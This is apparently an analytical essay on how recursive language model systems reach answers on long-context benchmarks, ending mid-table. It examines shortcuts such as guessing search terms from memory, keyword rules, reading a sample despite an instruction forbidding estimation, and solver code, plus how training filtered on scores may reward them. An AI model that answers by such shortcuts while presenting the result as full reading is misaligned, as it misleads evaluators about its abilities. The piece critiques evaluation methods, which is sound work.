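Researchers read the trace of a run, which is the saved record of its code, sub-calls and replies, to learn how the system found its answers. The score shows only how often the system was right, and the cost only puts an upper limit on how much text the models could have read. Published traces, and researchers' descriptions of others, point to four methods that can replace reading the full text: searching for names the model already knows, sorting lines by keyword, reading only a sample, and writing a program that solves the problem.

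Zhang and colleagues describe four runs step by step and caution that these examples aren't comprehensive. A recorded run is good evidence that a method occurs, but we can't tell from a few chosen examples how common it is.

### Searching for names that the question leaves out

Query 74 in BrowseComp-Plus asks who won a beauty pageant held as part of the thirteenth anniversary of a township's yearly celebration. The celebration is named after a vegetable stew flavoured with a salty condiment. The query doesn't name the dish, the town or any person, so someone working only from the documents would have to identify the stew, then the town, then the right year, and finally the winner. The collection has 1,000 documents and 8.3 million tokens.

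GPT-5, as the root model, began by searching for nine terms:

`dinengdeng, pinakbet, bagoong, Agoo, La Union, festival, beauty pageant, Miss, Dinengdeng Festival`

Only "beauty pageant" appears in the question, although "festival" and "Miss" are easy to guess from it. The other six terms come from the model's training. Dinengdeng and pinakbet are vegetable dishes from the northern Philippines, bagoong is the fermented paste that flavours them, and Agoo is a town in the province of La Union. The model had guessed the stew, the condiment, the town and the province before it saw any search results.

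The code printed at most five matches per term, with 400 characters on either side, so it produced no more than 45 extracts, or about 9,000 tokens, roughly 0.1 per cent of the collection. One extract came from a promising article, and a sub-call on it named the winner as Maria Dalmacio. Another sub-call reread the article and confirmed the year (2017), the thirteenth anniversary and the winner's full name, Maria Camille Dalmacio. A final sub-call only removed the middle name.

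The answer was correct, and the run cost $0.079. At GPT-5-mini's price of about 25 cents per million input tokens, $0.079 would buy about 316,000 tokens, less than 4 per cent of the collection, even if the root model had cost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues describe BrowseComp-Plus as a test that requires combining information from several documents. In this run, the model supplied most of the facts from memory and needed one article for the last step. The correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the system can combine facts from several documents, and no evidence that GPT-5 can use 8.3 million tokens of context.

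The run is still fair evidence that the system can answer such a question from the documents. The winner's name was not among the search terms, and the article confirmed it. A thirteenth anniversary in 2017 also means the festival began in 2004 or 2005, within the question's range. The guessed names may have been unnecessary, since a search for "beauty pageant" alone might have found the article. Zhang and colleagues don't report which term led to it.

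The run cost only about one-twelfth of the average for the RLM with GPT-5 on this benchmark, but its method was not unique. Zhang and colleagues write that models used prior knowledge to narrow the search "in many cases". Other runs look more thorough. For a CodeQA question about a repository of 900,000 tokens, the root model divided the code into parts, sent them to sub-calls and combined the clues they returned. That run cost $0.27, more than three times as much as the first, for about a ninth of the text. Reading the whole repository once with GPT-5-mini would cost about $0.23, so this run could have covered everything.

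*GrepSeek* (2026) strictly limits how much outside knowledge an agent can use in the example runs it selects for training. It instructs a judge model that an agent can legitimately know only the question, the output of its earlier steps, and what any educated reader would know without consulting Wikipedia. Synonyms are acceptable, and so is the fact that Delhi is in India, but the fact that the Oberoi Group, a hotel company, is based in Delhi is too specific. GPT-5's opening search would almost certainly fail this test. The rule makes sense for teaching or measuring evidence-gathering, but it is too strict for judging a practical research tool, since a librarian who knew Philippine cooking would start with the same words as GPT-5.

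Prior knowledge can also lead a system to a wrong answer. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, for example, DeepSeek answered a needle-in-a-haystack question with the magic numbers of nuclear physics. GPT-5 reduced this risk by searching for two possible stews and checking its answer against an article.

Search terms can come from the text instead. In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave systems 320 shuffled records of Python computations and asked them to follow an eight-step calculation, citing a record for each step. OpenCode took the output of one step and searched for records that used it as input, then checked which of the matching functions did what the next step required. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this method scored 96 per cent, compared with 94 per cent when the model received the full input, but it cost about twice as much.

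These searches would pass GrepSeek's rule because each term came from earlier output. They also let the agent look up results it would otherwise have had to compute. The lookup is not a shortcut here, because Pham and colleagues designed the task to test whether systems can reuse earlier results.

### Sorting lines by keyword

According to Zhang and colleagues, RLMs without sub-calls were "forced to use keyword heuristics" on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, meaning rules that assign each question to one of the six categories by its surface words. They print no example from a depth-0 run, but a simple version might look like this:

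```
def label(question):
    q = question.lower()
    if "stand for" in q:        return "abbreviation"
    if "how many" in q:         return "numeric value"
    if q.startswith("who"):     return "human being"
    if q.startswith("where"):   return "location"
    if q.startswith("what is"): return "description"
    return "entity"
```

The table applies these rules to six questions from the texts in the recorded runs. The middle column gives the category a reader would probably choose.

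| Question | Reader's category | Category from the rules |
|---|---|---|
| What does IOC stand for? | Abbreviation | Abbreviation |
| What is a tonne? | Description | Description |
| What articles of clothing are tokens in Monopoly? | Entity | Entity |
| What is the current unemployment rate in the U.S.? | Numeric value | Description |
| What two New York Yankee pitchers swapped wives and families? | Human being | Entity |
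| Name the child left on a doorstep at the beginning of Gasoline Alley. | Human being | Entity |

The code checks every line, but no model reads most of them. A more careful programmer could add rules for "rate" and "name the child", and a model that prints a few hundred lines can improve its rules as it goes. But each new rule covers only cases that someone has noticed, and the unread lines may contain others.

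Rules like these can still produce right answers. Many OOLONG questions ask only which of two categories is more common, so errors that are small or cancel out don't change the answer. The Codex agent in the experiment by Lumer and colleagues did well on OOLONG with regex searches, and Qwen3-Coder scored nearly as well without sub-calls as with them. A reader can't tell from the scores alone whether a system interpreted the lines or matched words.

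The errors can also all be in the same direction. Suppose 25 per cent of the questions ask for a number and 20 per cent ask for a description, and the rules misclassify one in five number questions as descriptions. The counts would then be 20 per cent for numbers and 25 per cent for descriptions, which reverses their true order. Applying the same rules to more lines would not correct this.

A good score obtained this way undermines the claim that the system interpreted the text. It may still be reasonable to claim that the system can make rough comparisons between categories, provided someone checks the rules against a sample of lines that a careful reader has labelled.

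Allowing sub-calls does not ensure that a model will use them. In their follow-up on harnesses, Zhang and colleagues counted the sub-calls that RLMs made on eight benchmarks. Before any extra training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, averaged about 2,600 sub-calls per run on CTC-Bench but 0.6 on OOLONG-Real, another part of OOLONG. On OOLONG-Real, it was therefore close to a depth-0 system. The root model may have read printed passages itself or used keyword rules, but the counts don't show which.

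### Reading part of the text and stopping

In OOLONG query 212, the model must decide whether questions about descriptions and abstract concepts are more common than, less common than, or as common as questions about numeric values. The text contains 3,182 questions, and its instructions include "Do not try to guess, estimate, or approximate the result." Qwen3-Coder, running as an RLM, correctly answered "less common than".

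Its printed code covers only 1,020 questions, or 32 per cent of the total. In a comment, the model proposes to "do 1000 questions" for better accuracy, and the loop takes questions in batches of 30 until it reaches or passes that limit. The comment suggests that the model was refining an estimate from a smaller number of questions, which the instructions forbid.

This may not be the whole run, because Zhang and colleagues print only one of the four blocks of code that the model ran in that step. The other three could have processed the remaining questions. The 382 sub-calls are more than the 107 needed to classify all the questions in batches of 30, but many may have been retries, so the count doesn't show whether the model classified them all. An evaluator would need the full trace before concluding that the system had read only a third of the text.

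Even if it did stop there, the right answer was not a matter of luck. Suppose that numeric values make up 25 per cent of the questions and descriptions 20 per cent, and that the system labels a random 1,000 of them without error. It should find about 250 numeric values and 200 descriptions, a lead of 50. The variance of that lead is

*n* × [*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²] × (*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1)

where *n* is the size of the sample, *N* is the total number of questions, and *p* and *q* are the two shares. The last factor reflects the fact that a sample of nearly a third of the text leaves less room for error than the same number of draws from an endless supply. The result is 1,000 × 0.4475 × 2,182/3,181, or about 307, which gives a standard deviation of 17.5. The expected lead is nearly three standard deviations above zero, so the sample gives the right order about 99.8 per cent of the time.

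The method becomes much less reliable as the shares get closer.

| True shares | Chance that a random 1,000 gives the right answer |
|---|---|
| 25% and 20% | 99.8% |
| 22% and 20% | 87% |
| 21% and 20% | 71% |
| 20% and 20% (an exact tie) | 2% |

Sampling also rarely gives exact counts. If 796 of the 3,182 questions ask for a number, an estimate scaled up from the sample has a standard deviation of about 36, so it will usually fall between 725 and 866 and be exactly right less than 4 per cent of the time. A sampling system could therefore do very well on comparisons with a clear winner but fail almost every counting task.

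The first 1,000 lines are a random sample only if the lines are in random order. The first five questions that the run printed date from September 2023, June 2023, January 2024, September 2024 and January 2024, so the text is apparently not in date order, but the six categories may still be unevenly spread. In the harbour minutes, the first third of the text would cover roughly the first 27 years. If the board stopped overruling its harbour master when a new chairman arrived in the fortieth year, a system that extrapolated from those first 27 years would badly overestimate the total. Choosing the same number of lines at random from the whole text would avoid this problem without extra reading.

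A system that gets the right answer from a sample has not shown that it can process the whole text, which is the ability that Zhang and colleagues want OOLONG to test. The answer is still evidence that the system can classify individual questions and estimate which of two common categories is larger.

Partial reading also appears in the follow-up study, in which Zhang and colleagues trained Pi, a coding agent with sub-agents, on short texts and tested it on longer ones. On tasks that code alone could not solve, Pi's performance dropped sharply, partly because it had learned to have sub-agents read fixed subsets of the data. A fixed amount of reading that covers all of a 32,000-token text covers only an eighth of a 256,000-token one, so a habit that amounts to full reading in a short test can become a shortcut in a long one.

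### Solving the problem in code

Some systems replace the model's reasoning as well as its reading. Zhang and colleagues tested this on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another. They compared GPT-5.2 alone with an RLM built on it, with and without hints about how to divide each problem into parts. Scores are the percentage of problems solved.

| System | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess | Overall |
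|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| GPT-5.2 with hints | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 28.6 |
| RLM | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 | 50.6 |
| RLM with hints | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 65.6 |

Without hints, the RLM gained 56 points on chess and 33 on logic, but it lost 20 on mathematics and 29 on computer science. Zhang and colleagues attribute its overall gain to the REPL. They don't print a chess run, but solver code is a plausible explanation for the gain on chess. A short program can apply the rules without error and examine thousands of positions, whereas a model that reasons in words has to keep track of the board itself. For many competition mathematics problems, such a program doesn't exist or is hard to find.

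The hints support this explanation. They tell the root model to "orchestrate", which means dividing the problem into parts, sending each part to a sub-call, checking the replies and assembling the answer. They forbid Python that does the mathematics itself and list warning signs, including brute-force search, game trees, simulations, programs that solve logical constraints, and code that runs for more than 30 seconds. They also tell the root model to start again if it has taken more than two turns and made fewer than three sub-calls. These instructions are so specific that they seem to have been written in response to earlier runs in which the model wrote solvers.

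The ban was apparently meant to raise the score rather than to protect the test. The hints include a warning that a model that just thinks harder in the REPL scores about 0 per cent, which is close to the RLM's 5.6 on mathematics. With the hints, the RLM's scores recovered to 32.0 on mathematics and 46.0 on computer science. The best mathematics result, 37.0, came from plain GPT-5.2, which had similar hints but used no code.

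Chess scores stayed near-perfect after the ban. There are two possible explanations, and the traces would show which is right. The sub-calls may have solved the parts by reasoning, in which case the RLM did not need solver code to do well. Or the root model may have kept writing solver code, since the ban was only an instruction and still allowed code that checked answers.

Whether the 93.0 on chess is a fair result depends on what LongCoT-mini is meant to measure. Motwani and colleagues titled their paper *LongCoT: Benchmarking Long-Horizon Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and a chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If the score is meant to measure how well GPT-5.2 reasons this way, solver code is a shortcut and 36.6 is the relevant figure. If the benchmark's rules permit code, 93.0 is a valid score for a system. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the rules.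 They present the results as evidence that RLMs enable longer reasoning. That is a reasonable claim about the whole system, but it doesn't hold for every subject, since scores fell in mathematics and computer science.

Programs can do the reasoning in long-text tasks too. In one task from Pham and colleagues, the system must find the 15 memos that contradict the rest in a set of 700 memos containing 2,500 statements. The contradictions appear only when memos are combined. For example, one memo might say that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101 and another that she is assigned to Monday at 9 a.m. Together, they contradict a memo that puts the course's teacher on Friday at 2 p.m. The agent mini-swe-agent collected the facts in a table and wrote a script to combine them and check each claim. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the systems compared as follows.

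| System | All 15 memos found | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full input | 44% | $1.17 |
| mini-swe-agent | 100% | $0.58 |
| RLM | 92% | $7.23 |
| OpenCode | 10% | $3.11 |

The RLM sent the memos to sub-calls in pieces. OpenCode often reread the memos or used separate model calls to check overlapping groups of them. Both did more work with models than mini-swe-agent did but found the full set less often.

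Pham and colleagues regard a table or graph of the facts as an efficient solution, so the script is legitimate for their purpose of comparing harnesses. The 44 per cent score with full input is a better guide to how well GPT-5.6 Sol itself can keep track of 2,500 statements and detect conflicts. The 100 per cent score does not show that it can detect every one this way.

For some tasks, a program makes length almost irrelevant. GraphWalks consists of questions about a network given as a long list of links. In the follow-up study, Zhang and colleagues found that models learned to write compact programs for it in every harness that kept the text outside the context window, and that these programs worked at any length. They trained the systems on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 1 million. A program that can follow links in a short list can also follow them in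 a long one, so success at 1 million tokens shows that the program is general, not that the model has become better at reading long texts.

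## Which long-context benchmarks can search alone answer?

Search alone can answer a question when a few passages hold the answer and the question contains words that lead to them. Most needle tests meet both conditions, and so do many questions about real documents. OOLONG doesn't, because its answers depend on categories that appear nowhere in the text. Some other tasks, such as finding the most common words, require processing every line but not understanding it, so a short program is enough.

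### How much text needs interpretation

Zhang and colleagues classify benchmarks by how the work grows with the input. The work is constant, or O(1), for a needle test and linear for OOLONG. They class OOLONG-Pairs as quadratic because doubling the number of lines roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

One way to judge what search can do is to look at how much of the text a model has to interpret, excluding what a program can match or count. In RULER, this is usually very little. Eight of its thirteen tasks are needle-in-a-haystack variants. Another, variable tracking, scatters assignments such as X2 = X1 through the text, and a program can follow them by searching for each name in turn. Two tasks require finding common or frequent words, which a program can do by counting. Only the last two, whose questions combine several facts, require a model to read ordinary prose.

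The table applies this measure to the main benchmarks. Some of the sample items are paraphrases, and the BABILong item only illustrates the type.

| Benchmark | Text that needs interpretation as the input grows | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Needle test | One sentence | What is the best thing to do in San Francisco? |
| Counting-Stars | 32 marked numbers | List every number the text marks with a star |
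| BABILong | A few short facts | Where is Mary? |
| BrowseComp-Plus | A few documents | Who won the pageant at the stew festival's thirteenth anniversary? |
| LongBench v2, code questions | A fixed number of files | Which statement about this repository is right? |
| AA-LCR | Passages in several documents | Which industries had the most consumer-related infringements? |
| LOONG | Some lines in each of several documents | Which of these papers cites which? |
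| OOLONG | Every line | Are description questions more common than numeric ones? |

The code question in the table is about a 900,000-token repository for fine-tuning image generators. According to one of the possible answers, the program divides its work into processes whose classes mostly inherit from `BaseJob`, so the processes can run in parallel. A search for `BaseJob` finds the relevant files. The model still has to read the code in them to decide whether the processes can run in parallel, but it can ignore most of the repository.

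LOONG is harder to classify. Its questions typically depend on every document in the set, so a set with twice as many financial reports has twice as many figures to find. But a model may need only a few lines from each report, and if all the reports use the same heading for revenue, one search pattern can find every revenue figure. The text it has to interpret then grows with the number of documents but remains a small share of the total.

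### Needing a lot of text and having trouble finding it

*Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) separates two sources of difficulty: scope, the minimum amount of information a task requires, and dispersion, how hard that information is to find. Dispersion increases when the wording obscures the information, when irrelevant text separates the pieces, or when the information appears in fewer places in the document.

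They illustrate the distinction with questions about the Wikipedia entry for New York City. The added last column shows how a system that can run code could answer each question.

| Question | Scope | Dispersion | Method with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the city's estimated population? | Small | Low | Search for "population" |
| How many syllables are in the document? | Large | Low | Run a syllable counter on every word |
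| Was the mayor elected before or after Hurricane Sandy? | Small | Higher | Search for "mayor" and "Sandy", then compare the dates |
| What makes the city prominent in the world? | Large | High | Have models read most of the text |

Goldman and colleagues argued in 2024 that few benchmarks combined large scope with high dispersion, though they acknowledge that their placement of the benchmarks is subjective. They also observed that the tasks with the largest scope, such as extracting common words, were artificial and low in dispersion. Such tasks may still be hard for a model with only its context window, but they are trivial for one that can run a word counter.

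Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, turned the two ideas into numbers. Their measure of scope is the number of evidence tokens divided by the length of the text. For dispersion, they take all the text that isn't evidence and calculate what share of it lies between the first and last pieces of evidence:

dispersion = (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*)

where *L* is the length of the text, *S* is the total length of the evidence, and *H* is the distance from the start of the first piece to the end of the last.

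The harbour board's loan is recorded in the third year and its repayment in the sixtieth. If each entry has 100 tokens and falls in the middle of its year, the scope is 200/500,000, or 0.04 per cent. The entries are about 356,000 tokens apart, so the dispersion is about 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Despite this high dispersion, a single regex search for the lender's name finds both entries if both contain it. Distance within the text hardly matters to a search program, but the search fails when the information is hard to recognise from the wording, which is the first kind of dispersion that Goldman and colleagues describe.

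Qin and colleagues tested four models with the full text in the context window. They estimated how much the score falls when a question moves from the lower to the upper quartile on one measure, with the others held fixed. The fall was 2.1 points for scope (the amount of evidence), 1.7 for length, 1.6 for the number of dependent reasoning steps, and 1.1 for dispersion. Scope was therefore at least as closely linked to difficulty as length was. These are associations for models that read everything, and dispersion could have quite a different effect on a system that searches.

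Their benchmark also suggests how little text a typical question needs. Across 6,550 questions from 17 sources, the median share of the text that counted as evidence was 0.66 per cent. In a text of the median length, 103,000 tokens, that would be about 680 tokens, or a page or two. Qin and colleagues had chosen questions that require comparison, aggregation or several steps, not simple lookups.

This figure probably understates how much text long-context questions in general require. Where a source did not identify its evidence, Qin and colleagues retrieved likely passages and kept the question only if a model answered it correctly three times from those passages alone. A question that depended on most of a book would usually have been excluded. But they also expanded each passage to a full paragraph or table, so the strictly necessary text may be even shorter.

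### Rare words shared by question and answer

A small scope helps a search program only if the program has something to search for. One of Qin and colleagues' examples asks which film came out first, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*. Answering it requires comparing two release years, but both titles are rare words, so two searches would probably find the years even in a very large collection.

Researchers call it lexical overlap when a question and the passage that answers it share words. The overlap is most useful when the shared words are rare. The harbour minutes contain about 376,000 words. If "lamp" appears once in every thousand words, a search for it returns about 376 matches, while a search for "Tarrow Point" returns five. If an evaluator then adds ten times as much text from other harbours, "lamp" will have thousands more matches, but "Tarrow Point" will probably still have only five.

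Names do not always narrow a search this well. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) introduced NoCha, a benchmark of paired statements about novels, written by people who had read them. The two statements in each pair are nearly identical, but one is true and the other false. If a statement is about the main character, searching for that character's name matches most pages of the novel. The same paper criticises needle tests because the needle is unrelated to the surrounding text, which makes it easier to retrieve.

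Modarressi and colleagues designed *NoLiMa* (2025) to avoid word overlap between question and context. They also measured this overlap in other benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Word overlap |
|---|---|
| Original needle test | 0.905 |
| RULER, single needle | 0.571 |
| BABILong | 0.553 |
| NoLiMa | 0.069 |

Belcak and colleagues write that their needle-style benchmarks "often do not feature a clear lexical overlap". The first figure in the table contradicts this for the original needle test, and they partly attributed their perfect needle scores to shared words. Search may also work on RULER, despite its lower figure. If the question asks for the magic number that belongs to a named item, searching for the name is enough to find the needle, however the rest is worded.

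One NoLiMa item resembles the question about Helsinki and the Kiasma museum. In the needle, a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden.

A model with a search tool could still get there without reading the book. It could list Dresden landmarks from memory and search for all of them at once:

`Semper|Frauenkirche|Zwinger|Albertinum`

GPT-5 did much the same when it guessed the name of a Philippine stew. Modarressi and colleagues also removed distracting or conflicting passages from the surrounding text, so searching for a correct guess would probably return the needle and little else. NoLiMa keeps a search for the question's own words from finding the needle, but for a system with grep it may mainly test whether the model can think of the right landmark.

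Nobody appears to have published a test of NoLiMa with grep. The closest work from 2026 uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a retriever chooses passages and a model answers from them. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters and requires the model to cite the needle as evidence, so guessing the character's name correctly is not enough.

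The adapted test also has versions with a second needle that states a linking fact. In one version, this fact agrees with general knowledge, and in another it conflicts with it. If the second needle names the city, regex search could work again. The model could search for "Dresden", find the sentence that connects the city with a landmark, and then search for that landmark. This would still work in the conflicting version, but searching for landmarks recalled from memory would lead the model to the wrong place. Comparing the two versions could show how much a searching system relies on prior knowledge.

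Finding the right passage does not guarantee a right answer. *UNREAL* (2026) describes a NoLiMa experiment in which the right passage was always in the input and only the other passages varied. Retrieved passages lowered the score more than the same number of random ones, and the gap grew with the number of passages. This fits Liu's finding that rival statements hurt performance more than neutral filler. The experiment did not cover regex search, which would return different distractors.

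Outside needle tests, the word overlap between question and document depends on the kind of document. Sen and colleagues suggest that their grep comparison might turn out differently for scientific findings paraphrased across many abstracts, documents that rely on images, and questions about what code means. *GrepSeek* also lists sensitivity to wording as a limitation of its search agent and proposes fuzzy matching as one possible improvement. Fuzzy matching would help with spelling variants such as "harbor" and "harbour", but not with links that depend on meaning, such as the one between an opera house and Dresden.

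### Counting and copying in MRCR

*Michelangelo* (Vodrahalli et al., 2024) introduced multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), which hides the target passage among near copies rather than unrelated text. The model reads a long conversation in which a user requests many short pieces of writing, such as poems and riddles on various topics, and an assistant writes them. Several requests are alike. At the end, the model has to reproduce one particular piece, such as the second poem about penguins.

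A model with the full text in its window has to find the matching requests, track their order, and copy one reply without mixing in lines from the others. A later version, MRCRv2, has texts of up to 1 million tokens with up to eight similar pieces.

A model that can run code can avoid all of this work. Suppose that it has already split the conversation into a list called `turns`, in which each item consists of a request and the reply to it. Two lines then solve the example:

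```
poems = [reply for request, reply in turns
         if request == "Write a poem about penguins."]
Final = poems[1]   # Python counts from 0, so this is the second poem
```

The program copies the poem exactly, and it works as well for the eighth poem in a million tokens as for the second in a thousand. The model needs to understand the question and the layout of the conversation, but it doesn't need to read the poems.

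Whether such a program works depends on how the conversation words the requests and how the question identifies the piece.

| Design | Can a string program find the right piece? |
|---|---|
| Matching requests have identical wording | Yes |
| Requests follow a template, such as "Write a [form] about [topic]" | Yes, once the model has recognised the template |
| Matching requests paraphrase one another, such as "Some verse on penguins, please" | Only if the model anticipates the paraphrases |
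| The question describes the content, such as the poem in which a penguin loses its egg | Not reliably, because the poem may use other words |

Even if the requests were paraphrased, a system would not need to read the whole conversation. If each request has 10 tokens and each reply has 490, sub-calls could interpret all the requests by reading 2 per cent of the conversation. Code could then count the matches and copy the reply. A model would have to read the replies only if the question were about their content.

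MRCR is therefore a reasonable test of how well a model distinguishes similar passages in its context window. For a system with code, the first two designs in the table mainly test whether the model can parse a conversation and choose the right index. This may help explain why training on short MRCR texts carries over to long ones.

### Why OOLONG needs a model to read

Each question in the OOLONG texts has a date and a user number beside it, so a regex search can find every line from September 2023 or from user 14512. But the answers depend on six categories that the text doesn't give.

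Keyword rules or a sample of lines can sometimes answer a comparison question in OOLONG, but an exact count requires a correct label for every line, and a model generally has to read a line to label it correctly. In Goldman and colleagues' terms, OOLONG has a very large scope, and its information is obscure only because the model has to infer each label.

### Does OOLONG-Pairs need quadratic work?

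According to Zhang and colleagues, each of the 20 OOLONG-Pairs queries requires nearly all pairs of entries, so the amount of processing is quadratic.

Query 3 asks for all pairs in which both users have at least one question in the category "description and abstract concept" or the category "abbreviation". In the recorded run, Qwen3-Coder went through these steps:

1. It inspected the text and found 787 questions in about 77,000 characters.
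2. Sub-calls labelled the questions in batches of about 100, which took 76.9 seconds.
3. Python collected the labels for each user and found 131 users with at least one question in either category.
4. A double loop in Python paired each of these users with every later user in the list, which took about two milliseconds.

The number of pairs is

131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515

The 787 questions could form 309,291 pairs, but the models interpreted each question once and never compared two of them, so the reading grew linearly with the number of questions. Python did the pairing, which grows quadratically, almost instantly. The paper's other printed example fits the same pattern, since its list contains 10,731 pairs, exactly the number that 147 users can form.

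The run then failed because the system discarded this stored list and returned a different, incorrect one. The run cost $1.12, and most of the work came after the stored list was ready. That list may also have contained errors, since its accuracy depended on the labels from the sub-calls.

Pairing magnifies errors in those labels. If the 131 users are correct and another run finds only 121 of them, with no false matches, it has found 92 per cent of the users but only 85 per cent of the pairs (7,260 of 8,515). In general, a run that finds a share *r* of the right users finds about *r*² of the right pairs. The quadratic growth in pairs therefore makes the scoring stricter without adding to the text that must be read.

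A model without code has to write every pair itself, so its output grows quadratically with the input. At roughly eight tokens per pair, the list for query 3 would take about 68,000 tokens, more than twice the length of the input. Plain GPT-5 evidently didn't write lists that long on average. Its runs cost an average of $0.16. At launch prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, that pays for reading 32,000 tokens and writing about 12,000, including any hidden reasoning, which is enough for about 1,500 pairs at most.

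The length of the list doesn't fully explain GPT-5's near-zero score. If GPT-5 had written 1,500 correct pairs for query 3 and no wrong ones, its F1 score would have been about 30 per cent. It may have failed to classify the users, given up on the list, or made some other mistake. We can't tell which from the score alone, so the score is weak evidence about how well GPT-5 reads 32,000 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that a system can often solve a task about pairs by looking at each entry once, for example by using the inclusion-exclusion principle, which corrects a total for items counted twice. They reply that OOLONG-Pairs avoids this problem because its queries require the pairs themselves, not just their number.

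This reply is correct for a system that only calculates the total number of pairs. With 131 matching users, the formula gives 8,515 without forming any pairs, but that number would earn no credit. The reply fails if the system labels each user once and uses code to generate the list, as in the query 3 run.

The other queries have the same weakness. In the first ten, both users must meet the same condition. Five of these add a date limit, which code can check directly. In the last ten, one user must meet one condition and the other user a second condition. In query 11, for instance, one user must have at least one "entity" question and at least one "abbreviation" question, while the other must have exactly one "entity" question. If *A* is the set of users who meet the first condition and *B* the set who meet the second, one line of Python produces all the pairs:

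`pairs = {(min(a, b), max(a, b)) for a in A for b in B if a != b}`

If *k* users belong to both sets, the number of pairs is

|*A*| × |*B*| − *k*(*k* + 1)/2

The subtraction removes users paired with themselves and pairs that the loop would otherwise count twice. Set theory is enough to count the pairs, while the loop also lists them. Either way, the only step that requires interpretation is deciding which users belong in *A* and *B*, which a model can do one entry at a time.

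The amount of reading would be closer to quadratic if the condition depended on how two texts relate to each other. For example, a query about the harbour minutes might ask for every pair of decisions that contradict each other. A system could not find these pairs by labelling each decision separately, although it could reduce the work by first grouping decisions on the same subject. None of the 20 queries in OOLONG-Pairs has such a condition.

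## What does training teach these systems to do?

Most of the systems described so far use models that were not trained specifically for their harness. Prime Intellect argues that such models miss much of the benefit. In its tests, an RLM built on GPT-5-mini did worse than plain GPT-5-mini on web research questions until the company added instructions to divide each question and hand the parts to sub-calls. The company, which runs a platform for training models, expects training to remove the need for such hints.

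A model may score higher after training because it has become better at reading, at dividing a text so that sub-calls can read it, or at searching. It may also have learned a program that suits the layout of one benchmark. Most training rewards only the answer, so it can strengthen any of these.

### Imitating a larger model's runs

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a root model by having it imitate Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters. Qwen3-Coder worked as an RLM on 750 English tasks from LongBench Pro, a long-context benchmark, and plain Qwen3-8B answered its sub-calls. This produced 2,250 candidate runs, or three per task. The researchers then prepared the training data as follows:

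1. They removed every run that scored exactly zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072 runs.
2. They made each turn of the root model a separate example, with the history so far as the input and the root model's next output as the target.
3. They removed turns with a history of more than about 100,000 characters, their estimate of what fits in Qwen3-8B's window.
4. They used a script to repair common slips in the use of the harness, such as marking the final answer in the wrong way.

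The trained model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, beat untrained Qwen3-8B by a median of 28.3 per cent across CodeQA, BrowseComp-Plus, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs. This appears to be a relative gain, like the paper's other headline figures, so a score of 20 would rise to about 26. The trained model's runs were also more than three times as fast.

The gain probably did not come from better reading, because none of the training examples came from a sub-call. Zhang and colleagues excluded sub-calls deliberately, reasoning that answering one is ordinary work for a language model and that the hard part is learning to operate the REPL and judge when a sub-call is useful. The gain is also unlikely to have come from learning programs specific to LongBench Pro, since it appeared on four other benchmarks.

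Part of the gain may come from fewer mistakes with the harness. Zhang and colleagues report that correcting mistakes in the training examples made the trained model perform much better. A model that stops losing finished answers will score higher even if it searches and reads as before.

### What a filter on scores keeps

The first filtering step keeps any run with a correct answer, whatever its method. If one run sends every year of the harbour minutes to a sub-call and another happens to get the same total by counting the word "overruled", both stay in the training data, and the model learns to imitate both. The rule against one-turn runs removes those that answer immediately, but not those that search in one turn and answer in the next.

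Such a filter still changes the mix of methods, because the method that succeeds more often supplies more of the surviving runs. If a share *s* of the runs use search and succeed with probability *a*, and the rest read everything and succeed with probability *b*, the share of search among the surviving runs is

*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

This table uses invented success rates and assumes that half of the original runs use search.

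| Training tasks and filter | Search passes | Full reading passes | Search among surviving runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few passages hold the answer | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| Every line matters, only right answers pass | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Every line matters, any partial credit passes | 60% | 90% | 40% |

The choice of training tasks therefore matters as much as the filter. Tasks that search can solve will favour search, even if researchers hope to teach thorough reading. The last row resembles Zhang and colleagues' filter, which removes only scores of exactly zero. If a task gives partial credit, a rough keyword count can pass this filter alongside a careful one.

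Dividing runs into turns also gives long runs more weight in training, whether the search was thorough or aimless. A run of twelve turns supplies up to twelve examples, while a quick search of two turns supplies two.

### From 64,000 tokens to 1 million

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and training makes the attempts that earned more reward more likely. Zhang and colleagues used this method to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, as the root of an RLM with recursion depth 1. They trained it on MRCRv2, in which the system must reproduce one of several similar pieces of writing from a long conversation.

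The model trained for 150 steps on conversations of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, each with two similar pieces, or needles. It made four attempts at each example, with at most 20 turns per attempt. Before training and after every 50 steps, the researchers tested it on conversations of 512,000 to 1 million tokens with eight needles. Its score on these rose, although the training conversations were only about one-sixteenth as long.

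One explanation is that the model learned to divide the work better. It might cut the conversation into pieces, use a sub-call to list the matching requests in each, and combine the lists. A longer conversation needs more pieces, but each piece stays the same size. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a related design in which each call receives only its own subproblem and returns only the answer. In any such system, each call's input need not grow with the whole problem.

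The other explanation is that the system uses a string program like the one for the penguin poems. Such a program works at any length and for any number of needles if the matching requests share their wording.

The two explanations predict different traces.

| Evidence in the trace | Better division of the work | String program |
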